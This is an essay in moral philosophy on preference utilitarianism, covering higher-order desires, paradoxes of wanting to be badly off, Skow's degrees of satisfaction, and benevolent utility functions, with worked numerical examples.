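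In "Free Agency" (1975), Watson raises a similar objection about the self. Frankfurt had used second-order volitions to explain why some desires are more truly a person's own than others. Watson replies that these volitions are themselves just desires, so adding them to a conflict increases the number of competing desires without giving any of them a special position. A person may not care which of his second-order desires wins, and would then be a wanton about those. The same can happen at every higher level.

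Michael Smith describes a regress about motivation in *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), a symposium with Lewis and Johnston. Suppose my judgement that an act is desirable can motivate me only if I also desire to do what is desirable. I would then need a further judgement, that it is desirable to do what is desirable, to connect this desire with my deliberation, and it would be just as puzzling how that judgement could motivate me. Smith concludes that the original judgement normally motivates people without the further desire, though depression or exhaustion can interfere. A preference utilitarian could similarly say that satisfying P₁ is good even without P₂, and that disowning P₁ can at most cancel that value.

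The unwilling addict's numbers depend heavily on the exact rule. The last row assumes that he would keep all three preferences, including the craving, if he knew all the facts.

| Which of the addict's preferences count | Taking the drug | Refraining |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 6 | −6 |
| All except those he disowns | −14 | 14 |
| Only those that he endorses | −6 | 6 |
| Only those endorsed by a preference that itself counts | 0 | 0 |
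| Only those that pass Brandt's test | 6 | −6 |

Only the fourth rule leads to the regress. The addict's volition endorses his desire to refrain, but he has no preference that endorses the volition, so nothing counts. The second and third rules give definite answers because they use his attitudes to test which preferences count, without requiring the attitudes to pass the same test. A utilitarian who adopts either rule still has to explain why the test stops there.

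### Where the series might stop

Frankfurt foresaw the difficulty. He accepted that the series of higher-order desires has no theoretical limit, but thought a person could end it without being arbitrary. For example, a person may want, without reservation or conflict, to be moved by his desire to concentrate on his work. If he is asked whether he wants to want this, he can properly insist that the question does not arise, because his commitment is decisive. Frankfurt thought it relatively unimportant whether we say the commitment generates an endless series of confirming desires or removes the point of questions about higher orders. But a utilitarian who adds up the strengths of desires has to say the second, because if the addict's volition of strength 8 brought with it an endless series of further desires of strength 8, the addict would outweigh everyone else in the world.

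Watson calls Frankfurt's answer arbitrary, because making a decisive commitment seems to be merely refusing to go to any higher order of desire. Piper agrees in *The Problem of Rational Final Ends*, arguing that a person cannot simply decide whether any questions remain about something. If an issue is unresolved or suspect, a careful observer will keep raising questions about it, however decisive the person feels. Someone who stops because she lacks stamina or interest gives no authority to the desires at which she stops.

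Frankfurt later compared the decision with checking a sum. A person could keep checking for ever, but stopping is not arbitrary once she is confident that further checks would give the same result. The comparison is partly helpful, since someone who has thought about a desire from several sides and keeps reaching the same verdict does not stop merely because she is tired. But a sum has a right answer whatever the person decides, and Frankfurt's theory provides no such answer for desires.

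In still later work he relied less on decision. He proposed that a person identifies with a desire if she is satisfied with it, meaning that she has no wish to change how things stand. This avoids the regress, because the absence of a wish is not a further desire and needs no endorsement. But a wanton has no wish to change his desires either. We could add that the person must have considered the matter first, but then the authority seems to come from her assessment, and we can ask what gives the assessment that authority. Conditioning can also produce satisfaction. In his introduction to *Free Will*, Watson asks whether the citizens of Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whose society conditions them to want what it needs them to want, might have second-order volitions that work perfectly well.

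Watson avoids the regress by giving up the hierarchy of desires. He follows Plato in distinguishing two sources of motivation, valuing and desiring. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with the racquet, yet see nothing good in doing so, not even a good that other considerations outweigh. A person's values are the principles and ends that she would describe, in a cool moment and without deceiving herself, as making for a good, fulfilling and defensible life. They are mostly about what to do, not about her own desires, so they are first-order and don't start a regress. They are also hard to disown all at once, because Watson argues that a person can reject some of her ends only from the standpoint of other ends she holds, and that without any standpoint she would no longer be an agent.

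This would change what the preference utilitarian's formula measures. Watson points out that "what one most wants" can mean the object of one's strongest desire or the thing one values most. The addict's 20 measures the strength of his desire. If the formula instead measured how highly people value things, his craving might score nothing, and so might the squash player's urge. Watson allows that an unwanted desire can give someone a reason to act, but only a reason to get rid of the desire, by satisfying it or by taking a tranquilliser or a cold shower.

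Piper objects that Watson has only moved the regress. If people's values have authority because the life they describe is defensible, we need to know what makes it defensible and to whom. Calling it defensible is not enough, because someone might, in a cool moment, say the same of spending her evenings howling at the moon. Watson concedes that indoctrination is as much a problem for his account as for Frankfurt's, because upbringing can shape values as well as desires.

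Piper asks for a rational justification of people's final ends, which many preference utilitarians never promised. They can reply that if a woman really does want to howl at the moon, and disturbs nobody, it is better that she does. A utilitarian who counts every preference can give this reply, but it is less convincing from one who excludes the addict's craving because it lacks rational authority, since the preferences that remain may lack it too.

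Lewis's account avoids a regress by stopping at the second order, since it defines valuing something as desiring to desire it. But a person's third-order desires can conflict with his second-order ones. Suppose the man who is ashamed of his sexual inclinations comes to wish he were not ashamed. He desires not to have the inclinations, and he also desires to lose that second-order desire. By Lewis's definition, he still doesn't value what he is inclined to do, but it seems at least as natural to say that his wish to be free of shame shows what he cares about. If we exclude only disowned preferences, and let the highest one in the series count by default, the inclinations count again.

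Appealing to ideal conditions might help, because the man may not feel ashamed under them. But Lewis recognised that his definition does not specify which conditions are ideal or who "we" are. He also wrote that the theory does not quite imply that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but that it "comes too close for comfort". Brandt's and Railton's accounts give different answers about the addict. If we choose between them by asking which idealised version of himself the addict would prefer to follow, we rely on his actual preferences again. If we choose by some other standard, such as the importance of facing the truth, then something other than preference decides which preferences count. Piper thinks any adequate stopping point requires such a standard, independent of both the desires we have and those we should have, because part of its purpose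 is to tell us why we should have the latter.

It is also unclear why an idealised person's wants should have a claim on the actual person. Smith, discussing an argument of Philippa Foot's, distinguishes recognising a norm from embracing it. Someone can know that etiquette requires her to reply in the third person to a letter written in the third person, and have no wish to do so. Likewise, Ana might accept that with full information she would prefer a library to the orchard, and still not care about libraries. If the town builds one, it frustrates a preference Ana has in order to satisfy one that nobody has.

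Railton's version reduces this problem, because the informed Ana advises her actual self and can consider how much she would miss the trees, but the advice is still the informed Ana's own preference, so the problem remains. Heathwood considers theories based on idealised desires untenable. The same questions apply to coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal that AI should act on what people would want if they knew more and thought better.

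### When the object of a preference is another preference

Even someone who counts every preference has to score preferences about other preferences. Heathwood describes a smoker who decides to quit. For a month he craves cigarettes almost constantly, but all day he also wants not to have one. He never smokes, eventually loses the craving, and is grateful. Let us add that he dislikes being someone who craves cigarettes, apart from any effect on his health. He wants the craving gone, and whether it is gone is as definite a fact as whether an orchard survives. Ben Bradley has used a smoker of this kind to argue that a theory of well-being should not exclude second-order desires.

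During the month, his craving is frustrated, and so is his wish to lose it. Once the craving has gone, the wish is satisfied. On the satisfaction view, the value lies in the combination of his wish to be free of the craving and his freedom from it. On the object view, his freedom from the craving is valuable because he wants it. If he later forgets about smoking, the wish will disappear too. Anyone who holds that a preference and its object must exist at the same time will then count nothing.

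An idealised view can reverse the verdict on the month itself. In a variant by Heathwood, the man dies of an unrelated aneurysm just as the month ends. Had he known he would die then, he might not have wanted to resist cigarettes, and a theory that counts only informed preferences would imply that he should have smoked. But if he disliked the craving for its own sake, he might still have wanted to be rid of it.

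Ana's case can take a similar form. She expects to stop caring about the orchard within a year, but she now wants her present preference about next year's orchard to be satisfied. A year later the orchard is standing and she is indifferent to it. If she wanted next year's facts to match the preference she had when she formed the wish, she has got what she wanted. If she wanted to have the preference next year and see it satisfied then, she has not, because she no longer has it. The satisfaction view and the object view agree on this, but they differ over whether the value lies in the match she wanted or in that match together with her wanting it. Someone who requires a preference and its object to exist at the same time will deny that the surviving orchard benefits her on either reading of her wish.

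On the reading where she gets what she wanted, the orchard may also be counted twice. Suppose her preference for its survival has strength 10 and her wish to have that preference satisfied has strength 4. The orchard's survival then scores 14, whereas it would have scored 10 if she had never thought about her own preferences. A utilitarian who doesn't want reflective people to count for more can use the wish only as a test of whether the first preference counts, and leave the wish's strength out of the sum. This doesn't work for the smoker's wish to lose his craving. Once the craving has gone, there is no preference left to test, so if the wish's strength were left out, his success would count for nothing.

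## Whether a person can prefer to be badly off

If welfare consists in getting what one wants, it is hard to tell whether a person's wish to be badly off is satisfied. The answer depends on how well off he is, which depends partly on whether the wish is satisfied. Fred Feldman first published the resulting paradox in *Pleasure and the Good Life* (2004), as an objection to desire theories of well-being.

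Skow gives a numerical example. A man wants a cold beer, some salty peanuts and warm weather, and gets little of this, so these preferences together contribute −6 to his welfare. He also wants his welfare to be negative, for its own sake and with strength 10. If this wish is satisfied, his welfare is −6 + 10 = 4, which is positive, so the wish is not satisfied. If the wish is frustrated, his welfare is −6 − 10 = −16, which is negative, so the wish is satisfied.

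Wanting to be badly off does not always lead to a contradiction. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) describes a man who feels guilty about past crimes and punishes himself by taking an arduous, boring and insignificant job. His days are full of frustration, since to be bored is to want to be doing something else. Heathwood concludes that satisfying the man's wish to be badly off is good for him in itself, but that his frustrations must outweigh this good, because otherwise he would not be badly off and the wish would not be satisfied.

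The contradiction arises when a person's other preferences roughly balance. Let N be their total and S the strength of the wish. Welfare is N + S if the wish is satisfied and N − S if it is frustrated, so neither answer is consistent when N is at least −S but less than S. For a wish of strength 10:

| Total of the other preferences | Welfare if the wish is satisfied | Welfare if the wish is frustrated | Consistent answer |
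|---|---|---|---|
| −15 | −5 | −25 | Satisfied |
| −6 | 4 | −16 | None |
| 20 | 30 | 10 | Frustrated |

### Whether anyone could have the wish

The objection assumes that someone could have the preferences in the middle row. A desire theorist can deny this, and Skow gives the best case he can find for the denial. On one account of desire, wanting something means being disposed to do whatever one believes would bring it about. A desire therefore divides possible situations into those the person wants and those he does not. If a desire theory is true, no consistent division corresponds to the man's wish, so he cannot have it. He may say he has it, and even believe so because he paid a hypnotist to implant it, but he must really want something else. If he keeps frustrating his other preferences, perhaps he wants none of those to be satisfied. If he believes that knowledge is good for people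 and sets out to be as ignorant as possible, perhaps he just wants ignorance.

This becomes awkward when the other preferences change. Suppose the man wants peanuts with strength 20 and to be badly off with strength 10, and he gives in and eats the peanuts. His welfare is 20 − 10 = 10, so his wish to be badly off is frustrated and there is no contradiction. But his appetite fades as he eats, and the contradiction appears once its strength falls below 10. At that moment he would have to stop wanting to be badly off and start wanting something else, although he would insist that only his appetite had changed. A desire theorist who cannot believe this has to say that nobody can ever want to be badly off. But Skow also imagines a self-loathing man in a bar who knows some philosophy. He has no idea which theory of welfare is correct, but he is sure that he wants his welfare to be negative, whatever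 welfare turns out to be, and it is hard to deny that he wants this.

The denial also has to cover some desires about other people. In a case that Skow credits to a referee, A's only intrinsic desire is that B be well off, and B's only intrinsic desire is that A be badly off. If A's desire is satisfied, B is well off, so B's desire must be satisfied too, which means A is badly off. But A is well off, because A's only desire is satisfied. If A's desire is frustrated, A is badly off, so B's desire is satisfied and B is well off, which means A's desire is satisfied after all. Benevolence and malice are both common, and neither desire seems odd.

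Similar cases arise without assuming a theory of welfare. In a blog post, Pruss (2009) describes Malefa, whose only desire is that none of Bonnie's desires be satisfied, and Bonnie, whose only desire is that all of Malefa's be satisfied. Jerzak (2018), in *Paradoxical Desires*, describes much the same case using the strongest desires of Mal and Ben, and argues that we cannot deny that they have these desires. Suppose that Mal swats away whatever Ben reaches for and destroys his job applications. If he wants ice cream, we could say that she wants him not to have it, but this would not predict what she does when he starts to want macaroons. To predict that, we have to say that she wants him not to get what he wants.

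Perhaps each could have such a desire, but not both at once. Jerzak tests this by supposing that what Ben wants most is for his friend Monika to get a job. Mal can then want Ben's strongest desire to be frustrated. Later Ben forgets about Monika and comes to want most of all for Mal to get what she wants. If they cannot both have these desires, either Ben's change of heart takes away Mal's desire, though nothing about her has changed, or her desire somehow prevents his change of heart. Many philosophers accept that what people think about can depend on their surroundings. For example, someone who has only ever come across water cannot have thoughts about a different liquid that looks like it. But lack of contact explains that case, whereas Mal and Ben know each other well and understand what a desire is. The only reason to deny that they have these desires is that they lead to a contradiction.

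### Leaving some preferences out

A desire theorist can instead admit that some people want to be badly off but refuse to count that desire, perhaps because being badly off is not worth wanting. Bradley (2007), in *A paradox for some theories of welfare*, answers with the example of Jeff, who has done some very bad things and has a strong sense of justice. On reflection, he wants his life to go badly. We might think better of him for this than if he went on wanting a comfortable life, so his desire is not obviously unworthy. Skow notes that the paradox doesn't seem to arise for theories that count only idealised desires, because an informed person might not want to be badly off. That may often be so, but Jeff's desire comes from facing the facts about his past.

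Perhaps Jeff wants to suffer only for the sake of justice. A theory that counts only intrinsic preferences then ignores his wish to suffer, but it must count his desire for justice. If his life goes badly, justice is done and he gets what he wants. If this desire is strong enough to outweigh his frustrations, his life does not go badly, and the contradiction returns.

Counting only first-order preferences would exclude the wish to be badly off if wanting a bad life means wanting one's preferences frustrated. That isn't clear, because Skow's man in the bar doesn't know whether welfare has anything to do with preferences. Bradley's main complaint is that the rule excludes too much. It excludes the smoker's wish to lose his craving, and also the wish of a woman who reads a lot of Epicurus, rids herself of most of her desires, then regrets it and wants some of them back. If she gets them back,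 a desire theorist should say that her life has gone better, and would need a reason other than the paradox to deny it.

The trouble might lie instead in having a preference about one's whole life, since that life includes the preference. Bertrand Russell dealt with similar paradoxes in logic by ruling that whatever involves all of a collection cannot belong to that collection. Bradley replies with the case of a man who lives for two days and has one desire on each, about the other day. On Tuesday he wants Wednesday not to go well, and on Wednesday he wants Tuesday to have gone well. If he gets Tuesday's wish, Wednesday does not go well, which means he doesn't get Wednesday's wish, so Tuesday did not go well. But he got the only thing he wanted on Tuesday, so Tuesday did go well. If he doesn't get Tuesday's wish, Wednesday goes well, which means he gets Wednesday's wish, so Tuesday went well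 even though his only desire that day was frustrated.

Neither wish is about his whole life, so Russell's rule does not exclude them. Heathwood's theory does exclude them, because it requires a preference and its object to exist at the same time, and each wish concerns the other day. Bradley's example is therefore not effective against Heathwood's theory. But Skow's A and B can have their desires at the same moment, and neither desire is about the person's own life, so their case is effective against it.

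### Whose problem it is

Heathwood argues that the contradiction is not specific to welfare. A man might want, with strength 10, that his frustrations outweigh his satisfactions, while his other preferences again contribute −6. If his wish is satisfied, the balance is 4, and if it is frustrated, the balance is −16. In a simpler version, a man's only desire is that none of his desires be satisfied. Someone who thinks that welfare has nothing to do with desire still has to say whether these men get what they want. Heathwood calls these "everyone's paradoxes" and expects that whatever solves them will also solve the paradox for desire theories.

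Bradley accepts that everyone faces the more basic paradoxes, but denies that this puts everyone in the same position. Suppose the solution is that nobody in such circumstances can want his frustrations to outweigh his satisfactions. A hedonist can accept this and still say that people sometimes want their lives to go badly. A desire theorist can't, because on his theory a life goes badly exactly when frustrations outweigh satisfactions. His theory, unlike the hedonist's, therefore makes an ordinary-looking wish impossible. He might accept this consequence because the theory is attractive in other ways, but he can't say that every theory has it.

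Bradley warns that a solution to the liar paradox, which logicians have long worked on, may not carry over to this one. The liar paradox concerns the sentence "This sentence is false", which is false if it is true, and true if it is false. According to one proposal, every sentence implicitly asserts its own truth. The liar sentence then asserts that it is both true and false, so it contradicts itself and is false. Applying this to the man in the bar would mean that in wanting a bad life he also implicitly wants a good one, which is very implausible. There is also nothing strange about the claim that someone's life is going badly, whereas there is clearly something wrong with the liar sentence.

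Jerzak thinks one solution covers both. He argues that it is indeterminate whether Mal or Ben gets what they want, just as it is indeterminate whether the liar sentence is true. It remains correct that Mal gets what she wants if and only if Ben does not, and that Ben gets what he wants if and only if Mal does. In ordinary logic, if an assumption leads to a contradiction, we may infer that it is false. Jerzak rejects this inference for claims that may be indeterminate, so we cannot argue from "Mal cannot be getting what she wants" to "Mal is not getting what she wants".

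Jerzak considers giving up the principle that someone who most wants a thing gets what he most wants if and only if the thing happens. If John wants a beer and drinks a poisoned one, it seems odd to say that he got what he wanted. Jerzak answers that John most wanted a beer without poison in it. This defence of the principle seems right, but a preference utilitarian still has to put some number in the sum for Mal, and can't get one from the claim that her satisfaction is indeterminate.

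### Satisfaction by degrees

Skow's own solution does supply a number. He allows a preference to be partly satisfied. Its degree of satisfaction, d, ranges from 1 for complete satisfaction to −1 for complete frustration, and it contributes its strength multiplied by d. The man's welfare W is then

W = −6 + 10d

We also need to know how d depends on W. Skow begins with the simplest assumption, which is that welfare can't rise above some maximum M or fall below −M. The wish to be badly off is completely satisfied at −M and completely frustrated at M, and changes evenly in between:

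d = −W / M

Putting this into the first equation gives W = −6 − 10W/M. Multiplying by M and collecting the terms in W gives W(M + 10) = −6M, so

W = −6M / (M + 10)  and  d = 6 / (M + 10)

If M is 90, the man's welfare is −540/100 = −5.4 and his wish is satisfied to degree 0.06. These values are consistent, because −6 + 10 × 0.06 = −5.4. He is only slightly badly off on a scale that goes down to −90, so his wish is only slightly satisfied. That satisfaction raises his welfare by 0.6, from −6 to −5.4, so he is still badly off.

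Skow's argument does not depend on the straight line or the limit on welfare. One might think, for instance, that the wish should already be fully satisfied at −50. The argument requires only that d change without jumps. As W increases from very low to very high, −6 + 10d then falls continuously from 4 to −16, so it must equal W somewhere, and that value is the man's welfare. A person whose only desire is to be badly off has a welfare of zero and a desire satisfied to degree zero. The equations for A and B, with straight lines for both, likewise give each of them a welfare of zero.

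The solution therefore allows people to want to be badly off, but it rules out an all-or-nothing version of the wish, one that is completely satisfied if a person's welfare is below zero by any amount and not satisfied at all otherwise. With such a wish, the man's welfare would again have to be either 4 or −6, and each value would imply the other. Someone might object that he has often had this wish, because in his worst moods he would have been content to learn that his welfare was negative and not content with anything else. Skow replies that this confuses a preference being satisfied with a person feeling satisfied. He thinks we can't tell by reflection how the degree to which our desires are satisfied depends on the facts.

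This is a smaller problem than denying that anyone can want to be badly off, but it is similar, since Skow too has to tell some people that they are wrong about what they want. He also gives up the simple rule that a preference is either satisfied or frustrated. If a runner wants to finish a marathon in three hours and takes a minute longer, Skow suspects that her desire is satisfied to some extent, but he has no general theory of how far it is satisfied, or of how slow she must be before her time counts against her welfare. He doesn't base degrees of satisfaction on degrees of truth, which he doesn't believe in, and he holds that it is simply false that she finished in three hours.

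For those who reject partial satisfaction, Skow sketches a version in which a preference is either satisfied or frustrated, but the person's welfare depends on how close it is to being satisfied. The mathematics is the same. The man's wish would be satisfied, since −5.4 is negative, but a satisfied preference no longer counts at its full strength, so the wish would add only 0.6 to his welfare instead of 10.

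### Other theories of welfare

Bradley shows that the paradox also arises for theories of well-being other than desire theories. Feldman proposed a form of hedonism that gives more weight to pleasure taken in things that are true. For example, a person's enjoyment of the thought that her friends like her is worth more if they do. Suppose that such pleasures count double, and that a man called Epimenides takes pleasure of intensity 10 in the thought that his life is bad. His only other experience is a pain worth −15. If the thought is true, the pleasure counts for 20, so his life is worth 5 and the thought is false. If it is false, the pleasure counts for 10, so his life is worth −5 and the thought is true. Bradley constructs similar cases for theories on which achievements or true beliefs make a life better, using a person whose project is to live badly or who believes that he lives badly.

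In all these theories, unlike simple hedonism, welfare depends on whether the world matches someone's attitude. A simple hedonist counts Epimenides' pleasure as 10 whether or not the thought is true, so his life is worth −5 and he is right about it. If his pain were only −6, his life would be worth 4 and he would be wrong. But the hedonist must then say that a life of pleasant illusions, such as a machine might provide, is as good as a real one. Harsanyi rejected that conclusion, but any theory that avoids it seems open to the paradox.

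Robert Mabrito returned to the problem in *Welfare and Paradox* (2013). Dale Dorsey has defended a theory that avoids Feldman's paradox by making a person's good depend on his coherent judgements about what is good for him. Someone can want to be badly off, but he can't coherently judge that something is good for him precisely because it is bad for him, so Epimenides' judgement would not count.

Davies (2023), in *A new paradox for well-being subjectivism*, argues that this avoids only one form of the problem. Davies imagines a man called Pythagoras who has always avoided the number ten for its own sake. Nine of his judgements about what is good for him are satisfied and the rest are frustrated, so that his welfare is neutral. Pythagoras also judges that it would be good for him if fewer than ten of these judgements were satisfied. If this last judgement is satisfied, the total is ten, so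 it is not satisfied. If it is not satisfied, the total is nine, so it is satisfied. The example works equally well with preferences.

Dorsey's coherence requirement does not help, because Pythagoras's views are coherent. If only eight of his other judgements had been satisfied, this one would have been satisfied too, making nine. Davies compares him with a customer who wants two cakes and can afford one. A stricter theory might count a value only if the person can fulfil it along with his others. But then someone who becomes a chef and still values being an accountant gives up nothing that matters to his welfare, whereas Davies thinks such choices are hard because they do involve a loss.

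Skow's method could perhaps apply to Pythagoras too. If his last judgement is satisfied to degree d, the total is 9 + d. If d also measures how far the total falls short of ten, then d = 10 − (9 + d), so d = 0.5. But Pythagoras cares about not reaching ten, and it is less natural to say that a total of 9.5 half satisfies him than to say that a man with a welfare of −5.4 is slightly badly off.

### What it means for adding up preferences

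The problem applies in full to a utilitarian who adds up everyone's well-being and takes well-being to be the satisfaction of preferences. If one person's welfare has no consistent value, then a total that includes it has none either. The object view doesn't avoid this if it gives the same totals.

A utilitarian who adds up satisfied preferences directly can hold some other theory of well-being, such as hedonism. Whether the man in the bar is badly off then depends on his pleasure and pain, and his wish is no harder to score than Ana's wish about the orchard. But this utilitarian still has to score Heathwood's man who wants his frustrations to outweigh his satisfactions. And Bradley notes that similar paradoxes arise for theories about the value of whole outcomes. Suppose a misanthrope moves to Ana's town. He doesn't care about the orchard, but wants, with strength 10, the actual outcome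 to have a negative score. Everyone else's preferences give keeping the orchard a score of 2. If his wish is satisfied, the score rises to 12, which means his wish is frustrated. If it is frustrated, the score falls to −8, which means it is satisfied. Cutting the orchard down gives 8 or −12 and leads to the same contradiction, so the formula can no longer rank the two options.

Harsanyi would exclude the misanthrope because his preference is malicious. That would not deal with someone like Jeff, who might want a bad outcome because he thinks the town, himself included, deserves one. Skow's method deals with both cases. If scores run from −90 to 90, keeping the orchard scores 2 × 90/100 = 1.8 and cutting it down scores −1.8, so the town should keep it, as before. The wish brings both scores slightly closer to zero but doesn't change which is higher.

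The paradox shows that utilitarians cannot count every preference people seem to have, treat each as either satisfied or frustrated at full strength, and still give every outcome a score. This does not mean that satisfying preferences has no value, or that utilitarians should count something else. The problem is also limited in practice. The misanthrope causes a contradiction only if everyone else's preferences add up to at least −10 and less than 10, which is unlikely in a large town. A person with a wish of strength 10 about his own balance can cause one in a town of any size. But any repair that scores his wish between −10 and 10 will leave the order of two outcomes unchanged if their scores otherwise differ by more than 20.

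## What is left to satisfy if people prefer only satisfaction

A wish to be badly off can leave the formula with no consistent score, while the far more common wish to be well off can leave it with two. Suppose welfare consists in satisfied preferences, and Ana loses interest in the orchard and everything else until her only intrinsic preference, of strength 10, is to be well off. If she is well off, her preference is satisfied and her welfare is 10. If she is badly off, her preference is frustrated and her welfare is −10. Both answers are consistent, and nothing else about Ana or the town settles which is right.

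Skow calls the welfare of a person who prefers only satisfaction ungrounded. He compares the case with the sentence "This sentence is true". Unlike with the liar sentence, one can suppose without contradiction either that it is true or that it is false, and no further fact decides between them.

Having other preferences does not always determine a person's welfare. Suppose the man whose wishes for beer, peanuts and warm weather contribute −6 also wants, with strength 10, to be well off. His welfare could then consistently be either 4 or −16. In general, if his other preferences total N and his wish to be well off has strength S, there are two consistent answers whenever N is greater than −S and no greater than S. If his other preferences total 20 and the wish still has strength 10, the only consistent answer is 30.

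Skow's method of partial satisfaction helps in some of these cases. If welfare runs from −90 to 90 and the wish is satisfied in proportion to it, the man's welfare is −6.75 and Ana's is zero. But if Ana's wish is completely satisfied at a welfare of 5 or more and completely frustrated at −5 or less, then −10, 0 and 10 are all consistent. Skow is willing to say that there may be no fact about how well off such a person is, but he adds that a consequentialist needs a definite level of welfare to give the outcome a value. A utilitarian could stipulate that an ungrounded preference counts for nothing, which seems reasonable but adds to the theory.

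### When everyone prefers that others be satisfied

If Ana and Ben each want only that the other's preferences be satisfied, either both get what they want or neither does. In a town of 1,000 people who each want, with strength 10, only that everyone else's preferences be satisfied, total satisfaction is either 10,000 or −10,000, and building or destroying a library makes no difference to the total.

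Even when one person has a concrete preference, it may be undetermined whether other people's preferences are satisfied. Suppose Carl wants the orchard to survive, while Ana and Ben each want everyone else's preferences to be satisfied, all with strength 10. Felling the orchard frustrates all three. Keeping it satisfies Carl, but Ana's satisfaction still depends on Ben's, and his on hers. The score for keeping the orchard is therefore 30 if both are satisfied or −10 if both are frustrated. If Ana and Ben cared only about Carl's preference, it would be 30.

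This suggests an objection to preference utilitarianism itself. The theory seems to require each of us to prefer that everyone else's preferences be satisfied. If we all complied completely, nobody would have a preference for anything in particular, and there would be nothing to satisfy.

How much this problem matters depends on what the theory is for. As an account of what makes outcomes good, the theory applies to whatever preferences people have. People do want orchards and libraries, and the theory doesn't imply that they should stop. The problem also doesn't arise for one person who uses the theory to guide her own motives. A mayor who cares only about the townspeople getting what they want still has their preferences to satisfy. She can even keep her own tastes, since satisfying them also counts toward the total.

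The objection succeeds against the ideal of a whole population who want only one another's satisfaction. But a preference utilitarian can reject that ideal on her own terms, because she can judge motives by their consequences, and such people would be bad at producing satisfaction. Her answer assumes that people can accept the theory as a standard for outcomes without acquiring the motive it seems to recommend.

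### Whether believers can keep their other preferences

Dietz (2021) argues in *How to Use the Paradox of Hedonism* that a rational person cannot separate the standard from the motive in this way. He starts from Joseph Butler's 1726 observation that people who want only their own pleasure will not get it. Butler thought that pleasure comes from satisfying desires for other things, so someone without such desires has no source of pleasure. Altruism helps only a little, because a person who wants only pleasure, his own and other people's, can enjoy seeing others happy but can't enjoy pizza or hiking. If everyone is like him, nobody gets any pleasure.

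Dietz extends this to theories on which well-being consists in satisfied desires. If well-being is the only thing desirable for its own sake, such a theory implies that only satisfied desires are worth wanting for their own sake. A rational person stops wanting something for its own sake if she believes it isn't worth wanting in that way. So a rational person who accepts the theory will want only satisfaction, and will then have nothing to satisfy. Dietz concludes that, other things equal, we should reject a theory of value if rational people who accept it are largely unable to get what it counts as valuable.

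The claim about rational desire has some support from experience. Someone obsessed with beating a video game may suddenly see that winning would be pointless, and it would be odd if his passion continued unchanged. Tastes seem to be a counterexample, since people want chocolate ice cream without thinking that the taste has any special worth. Dietz answers that people who deny it special worth may mean only that its value depends on their liking it. Anyone convinced by the video game example will be less willing to defend the satisfaction view by saying that Ana can go on wanting an orchard she believes has no intrinsic value.

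It is less clear that people who want only satisfaction must fail to get it. Dietz is right about someone whose only intrinsic desire is to have friends while intrinsically desiring to have them. She wants friends only as part of this combination, not for their own sake, so the combination never comes about. But if someone's only desire is that her desires be satisfied, Skow's comparison supports the weaker conclusion that nothing determines whether it is satisfied. She still has nothing to pursue, which may be enough for the objection.

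A utilitarian will probably resist Dietz's last step. Hare, Parfit and Peter Railton held that a moral theory can be correct even if people would do better not to believe it or try to follow it. Dietz grants that a theory is not at fault if people apply it badly, or if a demon punishes them for believing it. He allows that a theory with much better support than its rivals could be true and bad for us. His requirement therefore matters most when two versions of a theory are otherwise about equally good.

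The satisfaction view and the object view are two such versions, and Dietz's argument favours the object view. If Ana's wanting the orchard to survive makes its survival valuable in itself, she can believe the theory and still want the orchard for its own sake. The object view works less well for new desires. On the object view of well-being, someone who does not yet want to hike must believe that hiking is not good for her, so by Dietz's own principle it seems irrational for her to start wanting it. A utilitarian can partly avoid this problem, because on her theory a thing may be valuable if anyone wants it. Dietz also mentions a theory on which both the satisfaction of a desire and its object have value. Believers could then keep their ordinary desires, but a utilitarian would have to avoid counting Ana's 10 twice.

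### People who care about each other

Most people want other things besides one another's welfare. The puzzles in *Love and Spaghetti, The Opportunity Cost of Virtue* include one about Romeo and Juliet, who love spaghetti and each other, and who wear meters on their abdomens that measure their happiness. Let a₁ and a₂ be what Romeo's and Juliet's preferences about spaghetti contribute to their welfare, u₁ and u₂ their welfare as a whole, and k the weight each gives to the other's welfare:

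u₁ = a₁ + k·u₂  
u₂ = a₂ + k·u₁

Suppose spaghetti contributes 6 for Romeo and 2 for Juliet, and k is 0.5. Romeo's concern for Juliet first raises his welfare from 6 to 7, and hers for him raises hers from 2 to 5. Each then gains from the other's gain, which brings them to 8.5 and 5.5, and so on in smaller and smaller steps. Substituting one equation into the other gives the end point:

u₁ = (a₁ + k·a₂) / (1 − k²) = 7 / 0.75 ≈ 9.33  
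u₂ = (a₂ + k·a₁) / (1 − k²) = 5 / 0.75 ≈ 6.67

If neither cared about spaghetti or anything else except the other's welfare, both figures would be zero, because their love only multiplies what they get from other things.

If each cares about the other's welfare at full weight, as impartial benevolence seems to require, then k is 1 and u₁ = 6 + u₂ = 6 + 2 + u₁, which is impossible. If spaghetti instead contributed 3 for Romeo and −3 for Juliet, there would be infinitely many solutions. Romeo would be 3 better off than Juliet in all of them, but the equations would not determine how well off either was.

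A larger weight gives a definite answer again, but an absurd one. With k = 2 and the original figures, Romeo's welfare is −3.33 and Juliet's is −4.67, though both enjoy their spaghetti and love each other. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, quote the economist David Pearce's objection to such solutions. If Romeo's spaghetti gave him 1 less, we would expect his welfare to fall by 1, then Juliet's by 2, then his by another 4, and so on without end. But in the equations, both end up better off. Ray and Vohra also give an example in which each person's welfare is the square root of the other's. Both may then have a welfare of 0 or both a welfare of 1, so two people who love each other could be either happy or unhappy together.

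*Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom 1999) gives a general way to study the well-behaved cases, using the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices, in which the entries on the diagonal outweigh the others. A group of benevolent people is well behaved if the weights each person gives to everyone else's welfare add up to less than 1. A more general version of this condition allows the units of each person's welfare to be changed first. For two people, it requires only that the product of their weights be less than 1. In a town of 1,000 where everyone gives the same weight to each other person's welfare, that weight must be below 1/999, a limit that perfectly impartial people would far exceed.

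The trouble comes when people's concern for others leads back to themselves. If Romeo cares about Juliet, Juliet about her nurse, and the nurse only about spaghetti, there is one solution whatever the weights. Impartial people can also avoid the trouble by caring about what others get from everything except benevolence. Romeo and Juliet would then each have a welfare of 6 + 2 = 8. They can be as impartial as they like, provided they have some preferences that are not about each other's welfare.

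### Leaving out preferences about other people

Even when benevolence leads to definite figures, adding them up may be a mistake. Suppose two plans would affect only Gandhi and a selfish bully. The bully cares only about his own life, while Gandhi cares about both lives equally, so his preference for each plan is as strong as the total for both lives.

| | First plan | Second plan |
|---|---|---|
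| Gandhi's preferences about his own life | 10 | 5 |
| The bully's preferences about his own life | 4 | 8 |
| Total, counting only these | 14 | 13 |
| Total, counting Gandhi's concern for the bully as well | 18 | 21 |

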